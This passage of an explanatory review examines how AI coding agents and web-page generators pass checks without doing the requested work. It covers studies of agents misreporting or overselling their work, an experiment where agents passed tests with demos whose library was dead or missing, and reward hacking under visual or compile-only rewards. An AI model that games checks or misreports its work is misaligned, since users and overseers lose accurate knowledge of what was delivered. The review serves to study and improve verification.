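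This happened in 34 of 89 runs, but the share ranged from 10% to 60% across sessions. After the developer added three links at the top of the page, moving Logout from first place to fourth, the failure didn't occur in any of 26 runs. So even a careful count may apply to only one model and one page layout. An appearance-only check would have caught the failure, because the final screen showed Login where it should have shown Logout, and only someone who relied on the agent's message would have accepted the run.

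### Which failures get recorded

A failure becomes a case report only if somebody notices it and records it. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which the developer visibly objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by saying it had implemented interface behaviour when the developer could immediately see that it still failed.

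That figure is a share of objections, not of sessions or finished work. Version C of the note form could appear among the episodes only after someone noticed the misplaced text and complained to the agent. Tang and colleagues point out that failures developers quietly fixed themselves are also missing. Such collections therefore under-represent the failures that an appearance-only check is most likely to miss.

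The same selection makes trends harder to interpret. Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while objections per user message declined overall. The rise isn't statistically significant within either code editors or terminal-based agents taken separately. Terminal sessions have a higher share of misreporting (26.66% against 20.36%) and became more common over the period, which may explain part of the increase.

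Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for cases both through user complaints and in a random sample, which doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Their sessions came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of developers' work with coding agents. They first classified 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted after a user challenged them, and 69.3% overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. But the page still requested only 100 results, and a list cut off there can look complete.

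Yang and colleagues then drew 435 reports at random, one per session, and compared them with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 42%). One report described "infinite scroll" on a page that had a "Load more" button. The researchers also had GPT-6 Astra look for such claims using the records. Given a plain request, the model found 60% of them, while a checker built around the researchers' categories found 87%.

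*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce, August 2026) used a model judge to look for overselling, meaning reports that make the work seem better or more thoroughly verified than the evidence supports. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one borderline case that was not severe, the agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the link was on a page behind a sign-in and the agent had never been able to see that page.

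| Source | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with a false or unsupported claim | 435 random reports | 37% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreported work | 16,118 objections | 23% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | 4,788 public sessions | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | 3,627 of its own sessions | 0.1% |

The 37% and 1.8% figures both come from *SWE-chat* sessions, so much of the gap between them reflects different thresholds for how serious a false claim must be to count. The two Transluce figures use the same judge and threshold but differ by a factor of about 18 between two groups of users.

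None of these figures measures how often the software fails. A report can give the wrong number of to-do items even if the code is fine, and an honest report can describe unfinished work. *SWE-chat* found that 87.5% of sessions received a success rating of 50 or more, and concludes that agents generally fulfil requests. This is compatible with 37% of reports containing a false or unsupported claim, because much of the work behind those reports may still have been useful.

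## An experiment in which agents built for the demo that was tested

In June 2026, three Microsoft researchers had coding agents rebuild a software library and varied whether the agents could run the tests that would later score the work (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026, *Building to the Test*). In a case report, nobody has given the agent the same task without the check, so the report can't show whether the check changed what the agent built.

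A library is code that other programmers build into their own applications. The library in this experiment was the table component of Fluent UI, which Microsoft uses in products such as Teams. Users can sort and select rows, resize columns and move between cells with the arrow keys. The original has about 5,800 lines and works with React, a framework for building web interfaces. The agents had to write a version for Angular, another such framework. The task called for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out "monolithic demos".

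The tests, however, need a demo to run on. Developers of interface libraries usually also build demo pages that load the library and let visitors try each component. A Playwright script opens these pages, clicks, drags and types, then checks the effect. Its 222 tests include "sort arrow moves to clicked column" and "selection persists after scrolling away and back".

The agent was GitHub Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 as its model. Each model did three runs under each of three conditions, 18 in all:

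- **No access.** The agent can download the React source code, and its instructions tell it to build and test its components. It decides for itself when it has finished.
- **Access with a warning.** The agent also gets a command that runs the tests and a read-only copy of the official React demo pages. The instructions describe the command as a development aid, "not as the goal".
- **Access without a warning.** The instructions tell the agent to verify its work with the tests, and to stop when they pass and it has covered what the task requires.

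With access, the agent sees each test's name and whether it passed, but can't read the test's code.

### Whether the demo uses the library

The tests measure only how the demo behaves, and using the demo doesn't reveal whether it calls the library. If the demo calls the library to sort rows, a sorting test also tests the library. But a demo with its own sorting code would get the same result even if the library were empty.

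Ma and colleagues therefore audited the code of the 12 runs with access. They checked four functions in each run (selection, sorting, resizing and arrow-key navigation), which gives 48 verdicts. For each function, they found the library's code and the demo page that the tests operate, then counted the places where the page calls the library while running. Importing only a type, which describes the shape of data, didn't count.

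| Verdict | What the library contains | What the demo does |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Code that does the work | Calls that code |
| Dead | Code that does the work | Never calls it |
| Missing | Nothing, or only the visible control | Does the work itself |

In one run with a "missing" verdict, the library draws a resize handle and reports how many pixels the user has dragged it, but only the demo keeps track of the column's width. A programmer who installed that library would have to write the resizing code themselves.

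Reading code can mislead, so the researchers checked 15 of the verdicts with an experiment they call a no-op ablation ("no-op" is short for "no operation"):

1. Find the library method that does the work, such as the one that sets a column's width.
2. Replace its contents with an immediate return, so that it does nothing. Its name and inputs stay the same, so the program still compiles.
3. Rerun the tests for that function on the agent's own demo.
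4. Compare the results. If the demo relies on the method, some tests should now fail.

Two runs without the warning differed in whether the demo used the library's resizing method. In a Claude run, the demo called the method, and when it was disabled, column widths stopped changing and 12 of the 29 resize tests failed. In a GPT run, the library also had a resizing method, but the demo page never imported it. The page instead used its own function, which added the dragged distance to the current width and kept the column above a minimum. All 29 tests still passed when the library's method was disabled.

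The 12 failures in the Claude result also show that the tests check whether columns change width. This rules out the possibility that the GPT demo used the library and disabling the method left its score unchanged only because the tests lacked that check.

The researchers disabled the code behind all 12 dead verdicts, and the scores stayed the same. When they did this for three used verdicts, one for resizing and two for navigation, tests that had passed failed in all three cases. They made no such comparison for selection or sorting, although the audit found the demos' own copies of that code. The paper's abstract describes an ablation of each verdict, but missing code can't be disabled, and at least 19 of the used verdicts rest on reading the code alone. Any errors in those readings would probably make the audit undercount unused code, because it counted any match with a library name as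 use.

### Higher scores and emptier libraries

Most runs with access passed 221 or 222 tests. Without access, the scores ranged from 148 to 189.

| Model | No access: tests passed in each run | Access with warning: runs with dead or missing code | Access without warning: runs with dead or missing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

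The scores with and without access measure different things. Agents without access hadn't built demo pages that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote a set for each of the six libraries and made the pages call the library to do the work. A low score therefore reflected gaps in the library. When agents had access, the tests ran on their own demos, so the rise to 222 doesn't show that the libraries improved by the same amount.

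The researchers once made the same kind of mistake, without intending to inflate the score. One of their demo pages for a GPT library supplied navigation behaviour that the library lacked. After they removed that code, the number of tests passed fell from 170 to 148.

Access to the tests didn't always harm the library. One Claude run with access passed all 222 tests with a demo that used the library for all four functions. No run without access did as well. Running the tests repeatedly can evidently help an agent finish the requested work when the demo depends on it. Claude's runs with access took 65 to 221 minutes and ran the suite 35 to 114 times, while its runs without access took 17 to 27 minutes.

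One GPT run had access to the tests but never ran them. It lasted about nine minutes and delivered a library with no demo. The researchers later wrote a thin demo for the library, which then passed 161 tests, within the range of the runs without access. Every GPT run that used the tests left some of its library dead or missing.

In three GPT runs, the library had its own code for selection, sorting and resizing, but the demo used none of it. This dead code might work, but the researchers didn't test it separately, so a score of 222 doesn't show whether it does. Missing code, however, is a definite failure to deliver. Three runs, one by Claude and two by GPT, lacked library code for selection, sorting or resizing, and none of them had the warning. This suggests that the warning helped, but the pattern comes from looking back over 18 runs, and only a new experiment could confirm it.

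The 222 tests are functional checks, so they would catch a dead button or a page that only looks finished. Work without the requested library still passed, because the tests operated only the demo. More tests of the demo wouldn't have solved this, since a good enough copy of the library's behaviour would pass them too.

### What the agents said they had delivered

The agents' final messages gave little sign of the problem. One GPT run put everything into a single 1,758-line file with no library, but its message listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and reported that all 222 tests had passed. Another run's message announced a component library, but the only library file drew the parts of the table and left selection, sorting and resizing to the demo. A third run's message listed services for those three functions. The services existed, but the message didn't mention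 that the demo never used them, so a reader would naturally take the 222 passes as evidence that the services worked.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) later studied such reports from more agents. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, they asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell the user. When agents skipped files without telling the user, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they covered every file.

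Ma and colleagues use the term "validation self-awareness" for testing work as its eventual user would, without being told to. They found it in none of the 18 runs. In the Claude run that scored 189 without access, the agent considered testing in a browser but decided against it because the page rendered correctly and its unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, covered the logic. It did not detect the problems that made its work fail 33 of the browser tests.

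The runs with access are weaker evidence about this habit, because the instructions already gave the agents a way to verify their work. The agents wrote no unit tests of their own in any of those 12 runs. An agent may also stop after seeing a test fail. In at least 43 of 300 failed requests in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the agent had seen one of the grader's failing tests by name in its own output, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it.

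### Whether this is cheating or reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. Ma and colleagues say their result differs from most accounts of reward hacking because a correct library would pass the tests, the agents couldn't read the test code, and passing was never the stated goal.

The Claude run with 222 passes and a fully used library supports the claim that correct work can pass, but the problem here is that work without a library can pass too. Hiding the test code prevented agents from copying expected answers out of it, but the test names still revealed a good deal. One name gives the required height of a table cell as 34 pixels. The instructions without the warning put "Use 'wild-test' to verify" ('wild-test' is the test command) under the heading "Your goal" and made a pass one of the conditions for stopping.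 They also still asked for a reusable library, so an agent that built only a demo hadn't followed them.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the agents acted knowingly. Its discussion calls copying the tested behaviour into the demo an integrity failure, "gaming a proxy it knows to be a proxy", and then considers whether the agents simply failed to notice the difference. The evidence for intent is thin. One GPT run planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked three functions. But the Claude run that used its library throughout had a similar plan, to find the minimum implementation the tests required. The final messages don't settle the question either, since an agent could write the same message whether or not it had noticed the difference.

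The agents may also have made an honest mistake, because the instructions required reusable components but didn't say that the demo pages had to run on them. A programmer who knows the usual practice would assume so. Nobody has reported that these agents altered the tests or faked their results, so calling this cheating goes beyond the evidence.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward hacking" in a sense that doesn't require intent, which makes the term easier to defend. Agents were given 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel, with visible tests for individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check filtering, joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test might use them together. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the visible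 pass rate minus the hidden one. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's gaps were roughly 43 to 48 percentage points.

By that standard, a high score on a demo with no library behind it is reward hacking. But the definition is broad. Combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an honest programmer's bugs would also produce a gap. One agent in the study wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs, which is much stronger evidence of gaming than the gap alone.

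The *SpecBench* measure could also miss the failure in the table experiment. Hidden tests that combined sorting with selection would still run on the demo. A demo with working copies of both features would pass them, so the gap would be zero even if the library didn't exist.

### How far the result extends

The experiment covers one task and two models, both now older than the best available, with three runs per model and condition. The audit and the ablation show that a program can get a nearly perfect functional score even when the library is missing, but the experiment is too small to estimate how often this happens. For example, Claude's 0 of 3 with the warning is compatible with a true rate of more than half.

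The comparisons between groups are uncertain for the same reason. Two of Claude's six runs with access had dead or missing code, compared with five of GPT's six. Two of the six runs with the warning had this problem, compared with five of the six without it. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time in either comparison.

Several things also changed at once between the conditions. Agents with access to the tests also got the official React demo pages, which may have drawn their attention to demos. When the warning was removed, the stated goal, working steps, stopping rule and description of good work changed too, so a difference can't be attributed to the warning alone. A better test would keep the demo pages in every condition and change one sentence at a time.

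No replication appears to have been published so far. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, cites the experiment and reports a related failure in code with no visual interface. In Django, a framework for building websites, an explicit flush command should have sent waiting text out immediately but did nothing. The project's test writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, and checks whether a flush has occurred. A model from the Qwen family made every write trigger a flush, so the test passed although the explicit command was still broken. When Gao cleared the test's record of flushes after the write and then called flush, the repair failed. The repair had also introduced a new bug, because some outputs accept text but have no flush command.

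Gao also found five cases in which an agent's own test script used a stand-in for the real code. The scripts passed on the original faulty program, the correct repair and the agent's attempt, so a pass didn't show whether the agent's attempt worked. The GPT demo similarly passed all 29 resize tests with the library disabled. Gao searched 2,283 attempted repairs, but only for particular patterns in the code, so the five cases don't show how often this happens.

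Other work finds large drops when hidden tests replace visible examples. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents receive a written requirement and a few public examples, and must deliver a working agent. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) reports that systems scoring above 90 on the examples averaged 9.9 on unseen tests. The drop came partly from systems that failed to run and partly from solutions fitted to the examples. AgentSWE's tests run on the requested product, so they concern missing coverage rather than a demo that stands in for the product.

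### Testing the thing requested

*The Check Becomes the Spec*, a reply to the experiment by Crosley, a practitioner, accepts its result and proposes three changes: keep some acceptance tests hidden until the end, disable code to confirm that each check can fail, and import the finished library as a new user would. Hidden tests help against the failures in *SpecBench*, but tests that run only the demo can't show that the library is missing. Disabling the library's code or importing the library into a new project would show this.

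Crosley also describes the result as a library that no user could import. This description fits the run that produced a single file and no library, but the dead libraries contained as much code as working parts would, and nobody tried importing them.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives the general rule in its instructions for a model grader, which must run the actual deliverable through the interface its user would use. The instructions include the warning that "a green test suite alone can pass a proxy". The interface for a website is the page in a browser, and for a library it is the code another programmer writes to call it.

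For the six runs without access, Ma and colleagues used their own demo pages to call each library. Using such pages in the other runs too would have made the same 222 tests a much better check. This would have taken more work, because the agents had chosen different names and structures for parts of their libraries, and the researchers' demo code for a single library was between 1,240 and 3,392 lines long. A task that fixed those names in advance would let one set of demo pages test every library.

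## What happens when models are trained on visual scores

The agents in the table experiment met a test during a single task. In reinforcement learning, a score changes the model itself. The model writes several versions of a page for the same request, a scorer gives each version a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that versions with high rewards become more likely. Most of the web-page studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the others in its group:

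advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A version with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight versions of the note form. Two work, four look just as good but save nothing, and two are visibly broken. If a screenshot judge gives 0.9 to the six good-looking forms and 0.2 to the broken ones, each good-looking form gets an advantage of about +0.58, whether or not it works, and each broken one gets about −1.73. If training continues until every form looks right, and there are still two forms that save nothing for every one that works, the share that look right rises from 75% to 100% and the share that work rises from 25% to 33%. More forms work, but the gap between these shares has grown from 50 to 67 percentage points.

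The ratio may also get worse. A model can write a limited amount of code per answer, so if decoration earns more reward than database code, forms that don't work will start to outscore forms that do. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that the model keeps changing while the scorer stays fixed, so training can find and exploit the scorer's particular errors. A false positive rate measured before training may therefore underestimate the rate afterwards.

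In an extreme case from robotics, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a control program for a nut-assembly task using only a VLM's verdicts on whether the robot had succeeded. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the VLM often reported success before the nut was in place.

### Image similarity and VLM scores

*UI2Code^N* compares several rewards for training a 9-billion-parameter model that turns a screenshot into the code for a page. Every run started from the same checkpoint, a copy of the model that had already learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and used the same training settings except for the reward.

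| Reward | How it scores a page | Result compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | Compares the two images' lists of numbers | Worse on both benchmarks |
| Absolute VLM score | A VLM rates each page separately | Moderately better |
| Tournament | A VLM compares the pages in a group with each other | Best |

In the tournament, the VLM compares every pair of renderings in the group and judges which is closer to the target. A page gets one point for rendering, another for each win and half a point for each tie, while a page that doesn't render gets −1. Training with this reward raised the model's score from 79.3 to 88.6 on Design2Code and from 67.0 to 76.5 on a set of 115 real web pages. When the task was to improve an existing draft, training with the absolute score helped a little on synthetic pages but not consistently on real ones. Training with the tournament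 reward raised the success rate from 89% to 94% on synthetic pages and from 76% to 80% on real ones.

The paper's explanation is that a VLM's absolute scores are noisy and poorly calibrated. Picking the closer of two pages is easier than deciding whether one of them deserves 70 or 75. But the tournament can't distinguish a working page from one that looks the same but doesn't work, since the two would tie.

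CLIP similarity is a coarser measure and can stay high when the text in an image is wrong. *Unified Visual-to-Code Generation via Symbolic Rewards and Reference-Guided Code Optimization* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a chart with wrong axis labels and a web page with wrong prices and product names, both of which scored above 0.9. Training on this score therefore gives a model little reward for getting such details right.

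Even so, training on CLIP doesn't always make a model worse. In one comparison where Zheng and colleagues used CLIP as the only measure of fidelity, their model's Design2Code score for the position of elements rose from 0.852 to 0.875, and its colour score from 0.855 to 0.870. Adding a reward for matching the exact text and colours in the reference code raised these to 0.925 and 0.908. Whenever all of the model's attempts in a group were poor, their training also added the correct code to the group, so the model had good examples to learn from as well as a score. The *UI2Code^N* model was trained without these added examples, and it started from a checkpoint that was already good at the task, so its performance had more room to drop.

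The gains in *UI2Code^N* are mostly VLM scores, so the model might have learned to get higher VLM scores without making better pages. Human ratings of its edits to existing pages offer some reassurance, as they rose from 4.60 out of 5 before the reinforcement learning to 4.87 after it. The paper also checks for one shortcut, absolute positioning, which pins an element to fixed coordinates. A page built this way can match a screenshot perfectly but break when the window is a different size. The share of such elements on Design2Code was 0.7% before the training and 0.5% after it, so the model didn't gain its points this way. None of the paper's tests measured whether buttons work.

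In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) study what happens to such scores when models are trained to reproduce charts, tables and vector graphics as code. One common reward compares the text of the output with the reference text, and another compares images using DINO, an image model similar to CLIP. A table with wrong numbers and misplaced headers scored 0.92 on the text measure, and a chart with a wrong axis and misplaced bubbles scored above 0.99 on DINO.

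When Liu and colleagues trained models on these two rewards, the scores rose quickly and then levelled off. They read this as reward hacking, with the model raising its score while the rendered output no longer improved. On tables, the trained models ended up worse than the model they started from. The chart results fit that reading less well. The DINO reward raised the average chart score from 69.6 to 76.1, while the paper's own reward, from a model that lists each visible difference and grades its severity, raised it to 78.0. The gain from the cruder DINO reward was thus about three-quarters as large, and some of it came from more of the generated programs running. The levelling off is also weak evidence of hacking, because a similarity score can't go above 1 and has to level off eventually even if the model is learning the task.

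### Three screenshots and no click

In *ReLook*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to capture each page's behaviour as well as its looks by taking screenshots over time. Their scorer, the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-72B, gets three screenshots of each page, taken at one-second intervals after it loads. Nobody clicks anything between screenshots.

Such a series can show that a clock ticks, that a carousel advances by itself, or that a page goes blank when a script crashes after a second, but not what a menu does when it opens or whether a game responds to the arrow keys. All three versions of the note form would produce the same three pictures of an empty form. The reward doesn't depend on appearance alone, because the scorer also reads the page's code and might detect a Save button with nothing attached to it, but it has to predict from the code what a click would do.

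As a safeguard against pages that don't render, the reward is zero if any of the three screenshots is invalid. During training, the share of pages that rendered rose from about 40% to about 80%. On a set of 300 tasks, the visual reward alone raised the model's score from 21.59 to 24.89 out of 100, and adding the safeguard raised it to 25.84. These scores came from a different VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to produce pages that its training judge scores highly.

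The model could also revise its page after feedback, but some revisions made the page worse. Li and colleagues first tried a penalty for bad revisions. The model learned to avoid the penalty by revising less often, so they switched to a rule that keeps a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier attempt. With that rule, the score reached 27.88. Five people then ran pages from the original and the trained model for 100 tasks. They preferred the trained model's page on 50 tasks and the original's on 20, and found no difference on the other 30.

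### Code that compiles and shows nothing

A reward that doesn't depend on the rendered page can fail in the opposite way. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write single-file React applications. In one run, the reward came only from a compiler and a linter, a program that scans code for likely mistakes. The share of applications that compiled rose to about 74%, but the model had learned to write a minimal skeleton, with a header and a few labelled inputs, that was enough to pass both checks. It filled the rest with placeholders and repeated fragments, and the page came up blank.

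The compile rate counted these pages as successes because a blank page can render without an error. A glance at a screenshot would have exposed them, so the appearance-only check is the stronger one here. The researchers' other measure, in which a VLM picks the better of two screenshots, did reveal the problem, since visual quality stagnated while the compile rate rose.

Adding a language model that reads the code and rates how well it does the task restored page quality. A VLM that scores screenshots improved layout and legibility further, but Yang and colleagues found it optional, a finding that holds only for those two measures. They didn't operate the applications, so the code-reading judge may have passed many pages that look fine but do nothing. They also trained most configurations only once.

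### Rewards that combine looks and function

The obvious remedy is to reward both. In *WebGen-R1*, a model with 7 billion parameters generates websites of several pages, and a site that fails to build gets zero. Any other site gets

reward = visual score + 0.1 × (no runtime errors) + 0.1 × (correct answer format)

The visual score comes from GPT-4o and runs from 0 to 5. The other two terms are each 0 or 1 and have a weight of 0.1, so the maximum reward is 5.2, and the visual score accounts for 96% of it. The functional term only records whether the browser and server logs are free of errors. A button with no code behind it raises no error, so a beautiful site full of such buttons could earn the full 5.2. A site with a dozen runtime errors loses only 0.1, which a barely noticeable improvement in its appearance can offset.

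The paper acknowledges that a visually perfect page may have broken event handlers (the code that responds to a click). It rejects browser agents as a source of reward because they are expensive, slow and unreliable. It also reports that giving more weight to the error check tended to lower functional success when the format reward was small. That makes sense if the easiest way to avoid errors is to write less of the code that could cause them.

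Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *WebUIProof*, accept the expense of a browser agent. Their reward for generated code c and request p is

r(c, p) = α_m · r_metrics + α_v · r_vision + α_u · r_agent + r_penalty

The code metrics (r_metrics) give small bonuses for richer structure and for code that handles events. The visual score (r_vision) runs from 0 to 1, and r_agent is the share of a browser agent's actions that succeed. Penalties include −0.2 for invalid output and −0.05 for images from other sites. The paper sets the weights at α_m = 0.1, α_v = 0.6 and α_u = 0.3.

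The table applies these weights to two invented pages. One is attractive and dead, the other plain and working.

| Term | Weight | Attractive, dead page | Plain, working page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code metrics | 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.05 | 0.5 → 0.05 |
| Visual score | 0.6 | 0.9 → 0.54 | 0.3 → 0.18 |
| Browser-agent success | 0.3 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.30 |
| Penalties | | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | **0.59** | **0.53** |

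The dead page scores higher, and still would, by 0.54 to 0.53, if its code earned no points. Visual quality has twice the weight of function, so when code metrics are equal, a page that works perfectly outscores a dead one only if its visual score trails by less than 0.5.

A difference of 0.6 is large but quite possible under the paper's scoring guide, which gives up to two points for design, two for the number and variety of visible components, and one for overall polish. A plain form with three inputs might get 1.5 of the 5 points. A dashboard with tabs, filters and charts might get 4.5, even if none of the tabs opens.

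The browser agent's part of the reward can also miss features that are absent or only appear to work. During training, a VLM looks at the finished page and suggests actions to try. If the model left out a feature the user requested, nothing on the page would prompt the VLM to suggest testing it. An action counts as successful if, for example, the expected text appears, so version B of the note form, which shows "Saved" but stores nothing, could get full marks.

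Tsai and colleagues found that training on the visual score alone produced attractive pages that functioned poorly, while training on the browser agent's reward alone produced working pages that were visually simple. Moving weight from the visual score to the browser agent raised the share of pages on which every tested action succeeded from about 28% to 37%, and the share that built successfully from about 58% to 64%. They chose the 0.6 and 0.3 split as a compromise that kept the pages attractive.

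*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a reward from a model that assesses the interface raised functional accuracy on WebGen-Bench from 48.8 to 52.2 but lowered the aesthetics score from 81.5 to 71.3. When the assessor was also shown screenshots of GPT-5.5's pages for comparison, accuracy rose to 56.8 and aesthetics recovered to above its starting level.

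*WebVibe* (2026) gives function and appearance equal weight. Its reward is g × (0.5F + 0.5V), where g is 1 if the page renders and 0 if it doesn't, F is the share of functional checks that pass, and V is visual similarity to the reference. With the scores from the table, the working page would now beat the dead page by 0.65 to 0.45. The dead page would probably score even lower, because V is an average over several states of the reference site, such as an open menu or a second page, and any state the browser can't reach counts as zero. If the reference has four states and the dead page can show only the first, its V falls from 0.9 to about 0.23 and its reward to 0.11. Broken navigation therefore lowers the visual score too, which wouldn't happen if V were based on a single screenshot of the home page.

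### Function before and after purely visual training

Tsai and colleagues also ran the experiment most directly relevant to appearance-only checks, training two models with a reward based only on screenshots. A browser agent tested the pages the models produced before and after training. The scoring guide gave zero to blank pages and to pages with a visible error message. The comparable runs in *ReLook* used the VLM's score without the revision step. That VLM also read the code, so the score was not entirely visual, but independent unit tests measured the result.

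| Study and model | Functional test | Before | After visual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebUIProof, Qwen2.5-14B | General pages | 26.08% | 38.79% |
| WebUIProof, Qwen2.5-14B | 3D simulations | 32.44% | 36.47% |
| WebUIProof, MiMo-7B | General pages | 23.80% | 27.06% |
| WebUIProof, MiMo-7B | 3D simulations | 17.20% | 18.75% |
| ReLook, Qwen2.5-7B | Unit tests | 65.00% | 63.25% |
| ReLook, Llama-3.1-8B | Unit tests | 57.50% | 61.75% |

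Function improved in five of the six cases. Training on appearance evidently doesn't have to damage function, and for models this weak it usually helps. The one decline was small, and the Qwen model that declined improved slightly on a second functional benchmark, from 3.00% to 3.48%.

Much of the improvement on general pages comes from more pages building successfully. Before the visual training, 56% of the Qwen model's general pages failed to build, and afterwards 41% did. If the pages that built had kept working at the same rate as before, this change alone would have raised accuracy to about 35%, an increase equal to roughly 70% of the total gain. For MiMo, the lower build failure rate explains all of the gain. A page that doesn't build also looks broken, so a model can learn to avoid build failures from screenshots alone. A stronger model whose pages rarely fail to build would have less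 to gain.

All of the Qwen model's 3D simulations built both before and after training, so they separate the two effects. Accuracy gives half credit for partly completed tests, and most of the visual reward's gain on the functionality tests came from that half credit. The share of these tests that passed fully rose only from 19.7% to 21.0%, while the share that passed partly rose from 12.8% to 28.0%. With the combined reward, which also rewards interaction, full passes rose to 30.1%.

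None of these studies reports how many pages looked right but failed before and after training. *WebGen-R1*, which uses an almost entirely visual reward, gives figures that allow a rough estimate if rendering loosely stands in for looking right. After supervised fine-tuning, 30.69% of the sites rendered and 20.08% passed the functional tests. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 95.89% and 29.21%. If both percentages refer to the same set of sites, the share that rendered but failed rose from about 11% to 67%. More sites worked than before, but a site that rendered was also much more likely to be broken. GPT-4o both supplied the visual reward and powered the browser agent that ran the functional tests, so those results depend on the same model's judgement.

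## How well people and models grade generated web applications

Models gave most of the scores in the preceding sections, so those scores depend on how well models grade. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared model graders with human graders in *WebDevJudge*. They began with 10,501 requests from an online arena, where a user asks for a web application, two models each build one, and the user votes for the better result. They removed duplicates, requests that involved little interaction, and applications that failed to start or came up blank. They then sampled from the rest, and 654 pairs remained after further checks.

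Two of the researchers used both applications in each pair, then chose one or declared a tie. They declared ties in 109 pairs. For each request, they worked from a checklist written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about 30 yes-or-no items on the application's purpose, visible elements and behaviour. Their guidelines put working features ahead of looks unless the user had asked for a focus on design.

### Choosing the better of two applications

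The best model grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts on 70.3% of the pairs, and human graders agreed with them on 84.6%. A grader that always chose the second application would have scored 42%. Li and colleagues also varied what the models could see:

| Grader | First screenshot only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
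| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6% | 64.7% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

With only the first screenshot, all five graders scored close to 60%. Adding the screenshot to the code raised GPT-4.1's score by less than one point, or about five pairs. Screenshots helped so little partly because of the test's design, since the experts put function first and Li and colleagues had removed requests with little interaction. On static design requests, scores would probably drop less when graders see only the screenshot.

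An acceptance check usually covers one application rather than a pair, and the models did worse when they scored each application separately. GPT-4.1's agreement fell to 60.9% with code and screenshot, and to 54.6% with the screenshot alone. Li and colleagues also had UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces, work through the checklists in a browser. Its agreement was 60.6%, about the same as GPT-4.1's with code and screenshot. Operating the application didn't raise this grader's overall agreement, mainly because its mistakes in carrying out the tests added to the weaknesses of the checklists.

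Some of the graders' errors had little to do with the evidence. When Li and colleagues swapped the order of the two applications, GPT-4.1 changed its choice in about one in six pairs, nearly always favouring whichever came second. Graders also took checklists too literally. One item asked for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", and the page had the same row labelled "Presentation". A person accepted it, but the code-reading model and the browser agent both rejected it, although they had been instructed to accept equivalent features.

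These graders date from 2025 or earlier. Researchers have tested newer graders on other applications and with other kinds of labels, so the results below don't show whether graders have improved on these pairs.

### What arena votes measure

To find out whether they should use the arena users' own votes as reference labels, Li and colleagues had two experts grade 100 of the pairs again without a checklist.

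| Comparison | Agreement, ties counted | Agreement, ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with the original voters | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Experts with each other, no checklist | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Experts with each other, human-written checklist | 92.0% | 95.5% |

The 53% agreement between experts and voters makes the voters look worse than they were, because the experts agreed with each other only 65% of the time under the same conditions. The experts mostly disagreed about when two applications were equally good. When both sides had a preference, the experts contradicted the voters in 22.6% of cases and each other in 8.7%. Both percentages come from fewer than 100 pairs, but the difference suggests that ordinary disagreement between careful graders doesn't fully explain why the voters differed from the experts.

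Users may reward looks, which would explain some of their disagreement with experts. A user who glances at two pages and picks the prettier one will sometimes contradict an expert who tries every button. But the same figures would appear if some users voted carelessly, or if users knew what they meant by a vague request and experts had to guess. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the votes' subjectivity, users' differing criteria, and the lack of a second opinion on each vote. They didn't record which application in each pair looked better, so their comparison can't distinguish these explanations. That would require rating looks and function separately, then counting the votes in pairs where the better-looking application works less well.

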